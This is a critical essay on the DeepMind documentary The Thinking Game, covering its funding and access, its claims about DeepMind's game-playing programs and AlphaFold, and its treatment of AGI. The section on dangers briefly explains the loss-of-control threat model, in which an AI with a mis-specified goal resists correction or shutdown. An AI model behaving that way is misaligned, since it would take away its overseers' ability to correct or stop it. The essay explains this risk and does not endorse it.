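# The Thinking Game: Greg Kohs's documentary about DeepMind and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence

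## Who made The Thinking Game, and how much was DeepMind involved?

The American filmmaker Greg Kohs directed *The Thinking Game*, an 83-minute documentary about the British scientist Demis Hassabis and DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence laboratory he co-founded. It premiered in New York in June 2024 and has been free to watch on DeepMind's YouTube channel since November 2025. The film follows Hassabis and his researchers from programs that play games to AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and presents that work as progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI).

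AGI means AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one task. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. The film's publicity uses a looser definition of AGI. ROCO Films, a distributor that licenses the film, describes DeepMind's goal in its synopsis of *The Thinking Game* as AI that "matches or surpasses human abilities on a wide range of tasks". A system could meet that definition and still fail at many of an ordinary office worker's routine tasks, so a claim to be close to AGI depends a good deal on which definition is used.

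### DeepMind and Demis Hassabis

Hassabis was a chess prodigy who started playing at four. Before university he worked at the games studio Bullfrog, where he programmed simple AI for the characters in *Theme Park*. The film's title comes from a 1986 BBC interview in which Hassabis, then nine, called chess a thinking game.

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014 and in April 2023 merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups, to form Google DeepMind, according to Surf Wiki's *Google DeepMind*. It is now a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google had owned DeepMind for two years when Kohs first filmed there.

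Hassabis ran DeepMind throughout the filming, but stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026 to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, *Fortune*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis told staff that he believes AGI is close. He plans to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

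John Jumper, the other central figure in the AlphaFold story, has left DeepMind. He and Hassabis shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the system. In June 2026, after nearly nine years at DeepMind, Jumper announced that he was going to Anthropic, a rival AI company, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. DeepMind has also broken up the AlphaFold team after eight years. The reason, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, is that AlphaFold had largely done the job it was built for and researchers elsewhere were already carrying the work forward.

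### From AlphaGo to The Thinking Game

The film grew out of an earlier one about a 2016 match in Seoul between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion at the board game Go. Before the match, Hassabis wanted a record of it and asked Google Creative Lab, an in-house creative team, whether it had a camera crew to send. Gary Krieg, who later produced both films, then worked at the Creative Lab. He told the story in Ain't It Cool News' *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday*, a joint interview with Kohs from early 2025. Krieg and Kohs had met on Nike commercials, and Kohs had since done work for the Creative Lab, so Krieg regarded him as "a trusted filmmaker".

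The job was to document an event. Krieg and Kohs expanded it slightly by going to London in the weeks before the match to film the engineers locking AlphaGo's code. By the second day in Seoul, they had decided to make a feature film. The 90-minute film, *AlphaGo*, opened in New York on 29 September 2017, won the audience award for documentaries at the Warsaw film festival and was released on Netflix. It is now free on YouTube.

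DeepMind's founder asked for a crew, and the request went through Google to Krieg, a Google employee, and Kohs, a director Google already knew. Neither man had approached DeepMind from outside with an idea for a documentary. Krieg spoke of his Creative Lab post in the past tense but did not say when it ended, so it is unclear whether he still worked for Google while any of the later film was being made.

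*Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026), a retelling of a *Wall Street Journal* article by Ben Cohen in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, gives a grander account of the film's origin. It begins with Hassabis asking Kohs how one would document a scientific turning point comparable to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. This account is compatible with the request for a crew. The newspaper dates the question only to "nearly a decade" before January 2026, so Hassabis may have asked it before or after the Seoul match. Either way, the idea that DeepMind's work deserved a historical record came from Hassabis, the company's head.

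Kohs was an unusual choice to make that record because he had no scientific background. He had spent ten years at NFL Films, which makes films about American football, and his job there was to search stadiums for emotional moments away from the play. His earlier documentaries included *Song Sung Blue*, about a Neil Diamond tribute act, and *The Great Alone*, about a champion sled-dog racer who had survived cancer. Like *The Thinking Game*, both are portraits of determined people.

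After *AlphaGo* the two kept filming at DeepMind, following several lines of research without knowing which would succeed. Google describes the film as "filmed over five years". Kohs dates the journey from 2016, eight years before the premiere, but that includes his filming for *AlphaGo*, which began that year. The Express Tribune dates the work on *The Thinking Game* itself from 2018 to 2024. Kohs also said that the crew first thought of a Nobel Prize within their first year of filming, about six years before the prize came in October 2024, which suggests they started around 2018.

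That still leaves roughly six years rather than five. Five years of shooting plus more time for editing would explain the difference, but this is a guess. Gadi Elkon, in his interview *THE THINKING GAME*, also gave five years for making the whole film, so the number may be rounded.

### What the crew could film

DeepMind gave the filmmakers very broad access. Kohs told Ain't It Cool News that the crew "had full access to the lab" and could go anywhere they wanted. According to The Express Tribune, this included secure areas that the company hid even from some of its own staff. Much of the filming also happened outside the office. Kohs rode along on Hassabis's commute and filmed him at home, often between ten at night and four in the morning, without the rest of the crew.

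The only condition Kohs described was that the crew, who moved between DeepMind's research groups, could not tell one group what another was doing. The groups did not all know about each other's work, so the two filmmakers knew things that many employees did not. Allowing this took considerable trust from a company with competitors.

However, permission to film a meeting did not necessarily include permission to release the footage. Some of the projects that DeepMind kept from its own researchers were presumably unsuitable for public viewing, so somebody must have decided which footage could be released. Kohs and Krieg did not say in the interview how that was decided, or whether DeepMind ever asked them to remove anything.

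They did report one piece of guidance from Hassabis, who Krieg said told them early on to "focus on why we're doing it, not how we're doing it." This appealed to Krieg because he and Kohs were storytellers who wanted to film people. The advice is sensible for a general filmmaker, but it came from the film's subject, and it points away from technical detail that an outside scientist could check and towards motives, which Hassabis was in the best position to describe.

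Kohs shares responsibility with Hassabis for the film's thin technical content. He said he was "clueless" about much of the science. He would look up terms in his hotel room after a day's shooting, and he liked to ask researchers to explain things as if to a five-year-old. After the crew had studied proteins in earnest, the early cuts were too technical for test audiences, and the filmmakers simplified them. In a statement in Elon University's *'The Thinking Game' award-winning documentary coming to Elon on Oct. 17*, Kohs recalled rooms of scientists falling silent for minutes at a time, and said he learned to film the furrowed brows and distant looks of disappointment. He said he still didn't understand much of the jargon, but "the raw emotions were undeniable". A director who works this way will gather good evidence of how a project felt to the people on it, but is less likely to notice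 if somebody overstates a result.

The protein team was one of the groups the crew came across while wandering between projects. Kohs called them "ragtag", and at first he had no idea what folding a protein meant. He then read that whoever solved the problem might win a Nobel Prize. The filmmakers planned the film on a board of notecards, and they added a card with a doodle of a medal. To avoid jinxing it, they never used the word "Nobel" and called the card "ABBA", after the Swedish pop group. When Hassabis asked about the card, they told him only that it was ABBA.

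The story shows that from about 2018 Kohs had a triumphant ending pinned to the wall while he chose what to film. Krieg remembered the period more soberly. He said that on their first day with the AlphaFold team nobody expected a Nobel, and the problem looked as if it would take many years to yield any progress. Kohs agreed that they had filmed more head-scratching than anything else. The main advantage of arriving so early was that Kohs could film the doubts while the outcome was still open, instead of reconstructing them later from interviews with the winners. The prize came four months after the premiere, too late for the version that the first audiences saw.

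### Who paid and who had the last word

The Express Tribune reported that Google funded the production and retained the copyright. The report is second-hand, but there is little reason to doubt it. The same article defends the film against people who call it advertising, so its writer had nothing to gain by exaggerating Google's role. Google has since released the whole film for free on its own channel, which is consistent with owning the copyright.

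The credits in the film's Tribeca Festival programme entry look like those of a small independent documentary. Kohs directed, shot and co-produced the film, Krieg produced it, Steven Sander edited it and Dan Deacon composed the music. The production companies were Across the Pond Productions, Cityspeak Films and Reel As Dirt, which had also worked on *AlphaGo*. The entry does not list Google, DeepMind's parent company, which financed the film.

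The same list includes two executive producers, Tom Dore and Jonathan Fildes, but gives no employer for either. Executive producers often represent a film's funders. If these two worked for DeepMind or Google, DeepMind had a formal role in making the film as well as appearing in it.

It is also unclear who had final cut, the right to decide which version the public sees. The Express Tribune wrote that Hassabis trusted Kohs's instinct for emotion over corporate messaging, but this does not establish who held that right under the contract. Kohs and Krieg did not raise the subject with Ain't It Cool News, and Google did not mention it when announcing the free release. The copyright does not settle the question either, because a director can negotiate final cut from a funder who keeps the rights. A funder who has the right to interfere may also choose not to.

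The copyright gives Google control over where the film appears and on what terms. Google owned the laboratory, paid for the film about it, kept the rights and later distributed it on YouTube, which Google also owns. Even if nobody at DeepMind ever asked for a change, Kohs was making a film about his funder's subsidiary, and he depended on DeepMind for every day of shooting.

### Release and audience

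The film premiered on 7 June 2024 in the Spotlight Documentary section of the Tribeca Festival, which screened it twice more over the following week. The Vancouver and Tallinn festivals showed it later. On 17 October 2024, eight days after the announcement of the chemistry prize, Elon University in North Carolina held what it billed as one of the first campus screenings in the United States. Some American cinemas showed the film through the In Real Life Movie Club, and it reached the Amazon, Apple and Google streaming stores on 7 February 2025.

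Dartmouth Films distributed the film to British cinemas. The release date usually given is 21 March 2025, but BBFC's *The Thinking Game* (2025), the British film classification board's entry, lists 22 February. The March date is more likely, since *The Guardian* published its review on 19 March.

*The Thinking Game* was released like any other modest documentary until 25 November 2025, when Google made it free on the Google DeepMind YouTube channel to mark AlphaFold's fifth anniversary. Within four weeks it had more than 200 million views, which Hassabis celebrated publicly. By 19 January 2026 the total was approaching 300 million, according to The Express Tribune. Average daily views fell from about seven million in the first four weeks to fewer than four million in the next four.

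These are very large numbers for a film about protein structures, but a YouTube view does not mean that somebody watched all 83 minutes. The public count can also include views from paid promotion. When a company runs a video as a skippable advertisement, YouTube generally counts a view if a person watches thirty seconds of it or clicks on it. Neither Google nor The Express Tribune reported how many of the film's views, if any, came from advertising, or how long the average viewer watched.

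## What story does the film tell, and is its science accurate?

*The Thinking Game* tells DeepMind's story mostly in order, but Kohs returns twice to Hassabis's youth. Most of the results in the film are real and close to what DeepMind published. However, the film leaves out some context, uses the word "solved" loosely, and gives the impression that AlphaFold learned in the same way as the game-playing programs, which it did not.

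The film begins with DeepMind's founding. Hassabis and Shane Legg shared an interest in AGI, which few academics took seriously, so they started a company. Their first major investor, Peter Thiel, wanted them in Silicon Valley, but Hassabis insisted on London. They worked in secret for two years, and they first trained their systems on Atari 2600 video games from the 1970s and 1980s.

### Pong and Breakout

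Reinforcement learning means training a program by trial and error, with a numerical reward for success. Video games suit it because they already keep score. In the film, the researchers start with Pong, a simple tennis game, without telling the program what it controls or what it should do. It loses for so long that they begin to doubt the idea. Then it wins a point, and within three months it plays better than people.

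Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described the system in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The program receives the last four frames from the screen, converted to grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. A neural network uses these frames to estimate how much reward, based on changes in the game's score, will follow each available joystick move. The program usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes moves at random to keep trying new things.

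A point in Pong can come long after the stroke that won it, so the program needs a way to pass credit backwards. After each move, training nudges the estimate for that move towards this target:

reward + γ × (highest estimate for the next screen)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1, which makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now. At first, the estimates are random. Once the program wins a point by chance, the screens just before it gain value, then the screens before those, and eventually the stroke that won it. This helps explain why the program in the Pong scene improves so slowly before its first point and so quickly afterward.

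In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. After 300 games, the film's program plays about as well as a person. With more training, it digs a tunnel at one end of the wall and sends the ball through to destroy the bricks from behind, a trick nobody had programmed. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes the same trick.

The film is less careful about the extent of this success. It describes the program as playing 50 games at human level or better. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues tested their program on seven games, and it beat an expert human at three. By 2015 DeepMind had tested 49 games, and Kumaran and Hassabis reported that in more than half of them the program exceeded 75% of a professional tester's level, on a scale where random play counts as zero. "Human level" therefore meant three-quarters of a professional's performance,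 and the program fell short of that in many games. It made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long run of correct moves before scoring at all. No program succeeded across a standard set of 57 Atari games until 2020, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games.

DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game. Using the same learning method and settings for every game was new and impressive, but no single trained network could play all 49.

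### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Google bought DeepMind for about £400 million, which gave the researchers far more computing power. The film then moves to Go, which has more possible board positions than there are atoms in the observable universe. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against itself. It beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul.

The film dwells on move 37 of the second game, which commentators thought no human would have played. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, told MIT Technology Review that it surprised the program's makers too. The famous one-in-10,000 chance that a human would choose the move came from AlphaGo's own model of human play, not from a count of how often people played it, but it is a reasonable guide to how odd the move looked.

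In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in all three games. A speaker in the film calls this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that frightened the United States into spending more on science, and says it started an AI space race. The timing gives this claim some support, since China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 about eight weeks after the match. But a government is unlikely to write such a plan from scratch in eight weeks, so the match probably added urgency to work already under way. AlphaGo's earlier defeat of Lee may have mattered as much.

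AlphaZero, which followed, learned without any human games. DeepMind first did this with AlphaGo Zero, which it described as starting from completely random play (DeepMind, 2017). AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

For each position, AlphaZero's network estimates a probability for each move and forecasts the game's result. A search uses both to explore promising continuations and pick a move. At the end of each game against itself, the program receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then brings the forecast closer to the actual result and the move probabilities closer to those produced by the search. The improved network plays the next games, so the training data improves as the network does.

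In the film, AlphaZero starts the morning playing at random and is superhuman by teatime. This is accurate for chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. It passed the shogi program Elmo in under two hours and took eight hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

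But DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games, plus 64 more to train the network. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip. AlphaZero learned in so few hours because it could play an enormous number of games at once, whereas a human learner needs far fewer games.

AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. Its chess opponents were other programs, but The Reviews Hub's critic came away from the film thinking DeepMind had beaten human chess champions.

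### Liechtenstein and StarCraft

Kohs moves from AlphaZero's chess to Hassabis's own chess as a child. At 12, exhausted by a long game at an international tournament in Liechtenstein, Hassabis resigned a position he could have drawn. He looked around at about 300 strong players and wondered whether so much brainpower could have gone into something like curing cancer. The scene explains why he gave up chess as a career despite his gift for it, and it prepares the audience to see DeepMind's games as practice for something more useful.

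The film then returns to the laboratory, where simulated figures learn to walk and clear obstacles. Next it turns to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II. In this war game, two players build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only part of the map.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the program beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in private test matches. TLO normally played a different one of the game's three races. AlphaStar could also read the whole visible map at once, while its opponents had to keep moving a camera around. In the live exhibition in January 2019, MaNa beat a new version that had to move the camera too and had trained for only seven days. Ten wins and one loss is still remarkable, but the loss came in the only game played in front of an audience, under the fairer conditions.

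The film includes a figure of 800 clicks a minute for AlphaStar, which can only describe a burst, since DeepMind measured an average of about 280 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa. DeepMind argued that AlphaStar won through better decisions, but acknowledged that its bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either human player's, so speed may have helped in decisive fights. DeepMind later brought AlphaStar to Grandmaster, the top league, with a camera view and tighter limits on its actions.

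AlphaStar complicates the film's account of programs relying less and less on human knowledge. AlphaZero needed no human games, but the later AlphaStar began by imitating recordings of human players because StarCraft was too complicated to learn from scratch.

### Theme Park, Cambridge and proteins

After the StarCraft match, the film covers worries about military uses of AI, then returns to Hassabis's past for the second time. As a teenager he entered a competition to write a version of Space Invaders, which led to a job at Bullfrog. He programmed the visitors in *Theme Park*, who wandered about and reacted to the rides and prices the player had chosen. Bullfrog's founder, Peter Molyneux, offered him a million pounds not to go to university, but Hassabis went to Cambridge.

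The *Theme Park* scenes show that Hassabis was working on AI long before DeepMind. Two experiences at Cambridge motivated him further. He was a student there when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and was more impressed by Kasparov's mind than by the machine. He also heard about protein folding from a fellow student and came to think that solving it would need AI.

There is some evidence that Hassabis had not revised this history in hindsight. According to Fortune (2020), a documentary crew recorded him walking with Silver in South Korea after the victory over Lee, more than four years before AlphaFold succeeded. "I'm telling you, we can solve protein folding," he said, and added that he had thought so before.

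A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take years. AlphaFold's task, called protein structure prediction, is to work out the shape without the experiment.

The Reviews Hub praised the film for explaining how DeepMind proved its algorithms on games and then applied them to wider problems. DeepMind did carry over people, computers and general experience with neural networks from games to AlphaFold, but it trained AlphaFold mainly on amino acid sequences paired with structures that biologists had already worked out over decades of laboratory work. AlphaFold did not learn by reinforcement learning, and it had no opponent or game score to learn from.

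### How CASP keeps score

DeepMind tested AlphaFold at CASP, a blind competition held every two years. The organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have found but not yet published. Because nobody can look up the answers, CASP provides much better evidence than a test DeepMind designed itself.

The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. Assessors lay the prediction over the experimental structure and measure how far each residue, or amino acid in the chain, is from its true position. They work out the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and take the average. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. If 50% of residues are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and 100% within 8, the score is:

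(50 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 81.25

So a prediction can score above 80 with half its residues more than an ångström out of place. GDT also checks the position of only one atom in each residue, so it does not measure the side chains, which stick out from the backbone and often matter most when a drug binds.

The film treats a score above 90 as a solution. CASP's co-founder John Moult informally regarded a score of about 90 as roughly comparable with experimental results, which is a somewhat more modest claim.

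### From the 2018 win to the 2020 result

AlphaFold won at its first attempt, in 2018. The film gives its lead as nearly 50%, which fits the sum of z-scores, a measure of how far a team stood above the average competitor. On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold's total was 52.8 and the runner-up's was 36.6, a lead of 44%. On GDT, which measures accuracy, the lead was only about six points, so the film's figure makes the gap in accuracy sound larger than it was.

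| Proteins | Measure | AlphaFold | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, hardest | Median GDT | 58.9 | 52.5 |
| 2018, hardest | Sum of z-scores | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| 2020, moderately difficult | Typical GDT | about 90 | about 75 |
| 2020, all | Sum of z-scores | 244.0 | 90.8 |

The researchers were right to be unhappy despite winning. In the film, they conclude that their predictions are the best in the world but still not good enough for biologists to use. I think this is the film's best passage on how research works, because a company could easily have celebrated and moved on.

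DeepMind formed a new team under John Jumper that included people who knew biology, and they largely rebuilt the system. The 2018 version predicted distances between residues, then used a separate procedure to find a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, predicts the positions of the atoms directly.

AlphaFold starts by finding related proteins in other organisms. If two residues tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein, because a change in one often has to make up for a change in the other. The network compares this evidence with its current estimate of which residues are near each other, builds a structure, and feeds the result back in to refine it. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. The improvement had no single source. In the slides for his Nobel lecture, Jumper (2024) answered "All of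 it" to the question of which parts mattered.

The team did much of this work from home during the pandemic. The film follows their struggle with ORF8, a SARS-CoV-2 protein that dampens the immune response. ORF8 has few known relatives, so the team had little evolutionary evidence to use. It was one of the 2020 CASP targets, and DeepMind (2020) reported that its prediction closely matched the experimental structure.

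AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was 92.4 across all proteins. On the hardest group of proteins it was 87.0, just under the film's threshold but 28 points above its 2018 result on the equivalent group. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington came second. AlphaFold won by a large margin in a blind test against the best teams in the field, so it is hard to argue that DeepMind exaggerated the result.

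The film ends its AlphaFold story with the decision to predict every known protein and give the structures away. DeepMind released the code in July 2021, along with about 350,000 predicted structures in a database run with EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute. A year later they expanded the database to more than 200 million structures. Jumper compared this with about 190,000 structures found by experiment.

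The two numbers measure different things, because predictions vary in quality. When the large release came out, EMBL-EBI rated about 35% of the structures as highly accurate and another 45% as good enough for many uses. Well over 100 million of the predictions are therefore still useful, and anyone can access them for free.

### Did AlphaFold solve protein folding?

Google advertises the film with the claim that the team "solved a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". Moult, who had worked on the problem for decades and did not work for DeepMind, had already called AlphaFold "a solution" when the 2020 results came out. According to VoiceRank's summary of an interview with Jumper, published after he left DeepMind in 2026, the CASP organisers also called the problem essentially solved.

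They meant predicting a single protein's final shape. Structural biologists broadly accept that AlphaFold does this well for most proteins with a stable structure. But "the protein folding problem" also covers how a chain folds into that shape and what forces drive it, and AlphaFold does not simulate that process. Figurnov, a member of the AlphaFold team, said they avoided physical simulation because it needs far too many steps and because a protein's shape can depend on surroundings that its sequence does not specify.

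Another gap is movement, since many proteins work by switching between shapes and AlphaFold usually gives only one. Other proteins have disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold draws these as loose ribbons and marks them as unreliable, which helps users who check the confidence scores. The 2024 article *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*, reposted on Fudan University's website, says that AlphaFold 2 had solved one part of the problem, and "not the way a scientist would". Its successor, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules such as DNA.

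The Nobel committee described the work more narrowly than the film does. It gave Hassabis and Jumper half of the chemistry prize "for protein structure prediction" and gave Baker the other half for designing new proteins. It would be defensible to say that AlphaFold "solved protein structure prediction" for single proteins, but "solved protein folding" is an overstatement, and a general audience has no way to tell the difference.

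AlphaFold has had a large effect on biology, though it has not replaced experiments. In 2025 the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies research policy, estimated that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Some of that difference may be because productive laboratories adopted it sooner. The estimate still suggests that predictions and experiments work well together, since a rough predicted structure can help researchers interpret their measurements.

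The film's hopes for drug discovery are the least supported by evidence. Its speakers talk about Alzheimer's and other diseases, but finding a protein's structure is an early and fairly cheap part of making a medicine. On Google DeepMind's podcast, Jumper said that finding one structure costs about $100,000 and developing a drug costs about $1 billion. On his figures, a free structure saves 0.01% of the cost of a drug. It may save more by helping chemists choose better molecules, but companies still have to test those molecules in people, and AlphaFold cannot predict whether they will be safe or work.

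## How does the film present AGI, its benefits and its dangers?

In the film, Hassabis wants to build AGI and, along the way, to use AI to solve difficult scientific problems. Kohs presents AlphaFold as progress towards both aims, but it is much better evidence of progress on scientific problems than of progress towards AGI. The dangers of AI come up mostly in two passages, which give little idea of how the worst of them might happen or what researchers could do about them.

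### The case for AGI

The film's argument starts with the human brain, the only proof that general intelligence is possible. It then moves to the Atari games, where one learning method handled dozens of games. AlphaZero later learned without human examples, and AlphaFold extended DeepMind's work from games to biology. The conclusion is that if AI can make this kind of progress on proteins, AGI should be able to make it across science. Speakers compare AGI's importance to that of electricity, and one guesses that every future achievement in biology and chemistry will involve AlphaFold in some way.

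The point about the brain is sound, but it shows only that a physical object can be generally intelligent, not that DeepMind's methods will produce another one, or when. Birds showed people for thousands of years that flight was possible, but not when someone would build an aeroplane.

The Atari step is weaker because only the learning method was general; DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. AlphaFold is narrower still. According to VoiceRank, John Jumper says it predicts one kind of experiment extremely well but is not a model of the cell.

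The film's two great successes also differ in how they used human knowledge. AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by discarding it, while AlphaFold 2 drew on the knowledge of biologists. Jumper still disputes the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's view that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. He thinks that human hypotheses matter when data is limited. If he is right, a laboratory could repeat AlphaFold's success in many sciences and still have only a separate narrow system for each.

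The best argument for AlphaFold as a step towards AGI is that it did not have to be general to help. It shared people and computers with the game programs. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a history of the laboratory by a member of a Chinese AI lab, points out that AlphaFold 2 also used the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. Above all, AlphaFold showed that AI could produce results that working scientists wanted.

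In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, James Manyika, a senior Google executive, calls AlphaFold the "first proof point" for Hassabis's vision of AI in science. That seems fair, even from a colleague, but AlphaFold's success in advancing science doesn't prove that AGI is near.

### Games or language?

In the film, DeepMind pursues AGI by building programs that explore games and simulated worlds, somewhat as children do. The systems that have led the field since then started from text. Developers train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of writing, then use reinforcement learning to make it favour the answers people prefer.

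Hassabis was slow to take this route seriously. According to Huxiu, he thought language was not "grounded" enough in the physical world to lead to AGI. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the rival laboratory OpenAI, believed a program could predict words very well only if it had captured something of the world they describe.

In autumn 2019 an OpenAI researcher moved to DeepMind and wanted to warn Hassabis about language models. He could not reveal that OpenAI was working on a model ten times the size of its last, so he sent Hassabis an article he had already published, "Language Is Enough". DeepMind began its own project in 2020, aiming for 64 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. OpenAI soon released GPT-3, which had 175 billion. TianPan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, likewise says that he grasped the importance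 of transformers later than he should have.

Kohs was filming at DeepMind throughout this period, but the film shows only glimpses of the change. Near the start, someone asks an AI for help writing code. Later, a conversational system called Alpha discusses art, and a speaker reflects on what a machine could learn from all the knowledge on the internet. The film does not cover DeepMind's late start, so a viewer could easily think these chatbots grew out of the Atari and Go programs.

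DeepMind's work on games remained relevant, though. OpenAI later used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to reason through problems step by step, which greatly improved its mathematics. According to notes in *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, Hassabis has described the next generation of AI agents as "combining AlphaGo with Gemini", Google's language model. DeepMind was right that reinforcement learning would matter, but it underestimated how much a program could first learn from text.

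### Where the dangers come in

The film first discusses risk after AlphaStar's StarCraft matches, where a computer commanding armies leads naturally to the subject of military AI. It discusses risk again after AlphaFold's disappointing win at CASP in 2018.

| Danger | What speakers in the film say | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | AI could make war much faster | First |
| Surveillance | AI could make it more powerful | First |
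| Loss of control | People may not be able to control something cleverer than they are | First |
| Badly chosen goals | Even an aim like human happiness needs careful thought | Second |
| Machines made to seem human | This exploits human weaknesses | Second |
| Lost jobs | AI could displace workers as the Industrial Revolution did, and they will need support | Second |
| Disinformation | It is becoming more sophisticated | Second |
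| Weak global coordination | Humanity is getting worse at it just as AGI requires it | Second |

Kenneth Cukier, a journalist and author, gives the bluntest warning about misuse: "You can't look at gunpowder and only make a firecracker" (City AM's *This future of AI is examined in this exciting new movie*). Hassabis says that AGI will need controls. He considers the technology neutral and says its effects depend on how people use it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about AI for years, also appears in the film. None of the warnings gets much time, and Next Best Picture's critic described the sceptics' share of the film as a few snippets.

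The film's most alarming remarks are about losing control of AI, which might outwit financial markets and human researchers, and even subdue humanity with weapons nobody understands. The film does not explain why a machine would do this. The remarks closely follow a 2014 newspaper article that Russell wrote with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists.

The usual explanation is that developers may give a system a slightly different goal from the one they intended. A capable system might then resist correction, because being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal. The remark about happiness in the second passage touches on the problem of giving a system the wrong goal, but nobody connects it to the fear of losing control.

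The film also doesn't cover any technical work on AI safety, although DeepMind had done some. In 2017, about a year before filming began, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked better, so nobody had to write a precise definition of a good backflip. The experiment would have made a good scene, and OpenAI later used the same basic method to train ChatGPT.

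The second passage ends with a speaker complaining that the world would prepare far more urgently if it heard that an alien civilisation was coming. Oddly, the film then turns back to protein folding, with a call to put more effort into the problem and a new team to solve it. The editing makes AlphaFold feel like a response to the danger, but predicting protein structures does nothing about disinformation, unemployment or uncontrollable machines. At most, AlphaFold shows that the benefits may be worth some risk.

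### Is AGI coming whoever builds it?

One of the film's central claims is that AGI will arrive whether or not DeepMind builds it, so people should create institutions to protect themselves. Many companies and governments want AGI, and none of them can stop all the others. If a careful laboratory gives up, a less careful one may build it first. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while DeepMind was holding back its own chatbot, Sparrow.

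The strongest objection is that the people making this prediction are helping it come true. According to Huxiu, Elon Musk led the founding of OpenAI in 2015 to counter DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg set up Facebook's AI laboratory after Hassabis turned him down. DeepMind was therefore racing partly against competitors it had provoked.

Daniel Roher's documentary *The AI Doc* takes the opposite view, that AGI is not inevitable and that critics and the public can still push back, as Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* reports. Even if somebody will build AGI eventually, it matters a great deal whether that happens in three years or thirty. There is a good case for new institutions either way, but "someone else would do it" is a much weaker reason to build AGI quickly.

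### The Manhattan Project and moving fast

In the film, the Manhattan Project is both a model for DeepMind and a warning. The scientists who built the atomic bomb became so excited by the work that they considered its morality too late, and DeepMind should consider the morality of its own work earlier. This makes some sense, because it is easier to set limits on a technology before powerful customers depend on it. But Hassabis had also used the comparison to attract investors. Huxiu reports that he described DeepMind to Musk as a Manhattan Project, with himself as its Oppenheimer, and that Musk invested $5 million.

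Contrary to what the film suggests, some of the scientists did consider the morality of the bomb before it was used. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb. In July 1945, before the attack on Hiroshima, Leo Szilard and 69 others signed a petition urging restraint, but they had no power over the decision to use the bomb. DeepMind's scientists have a similar problem, because early moral reflection achieves little if Google makes the final decision.

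The film also rejects "move fast and break things", once Facebook's motto, because some mistakes with AI may be impossible to undo. This is plainly right about a system that could escape human control. At least one of DeepMind's backers was more worried about delay. *DeepMind and Google*, an article from the magazine *1843*, reports that Peter Thiel said in 2009 that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long. The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI starts to improve itself and progress becomes explosive.

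The best argument for moving faster is that developers learn a lot from real users, and that small failures now may prevent large ones later. Caution at one company also does not slow down the others. After ChatGPT appeared, Google rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, which made a factual error in its launch demonstration, and Google's market value fell by more than $100 billion.

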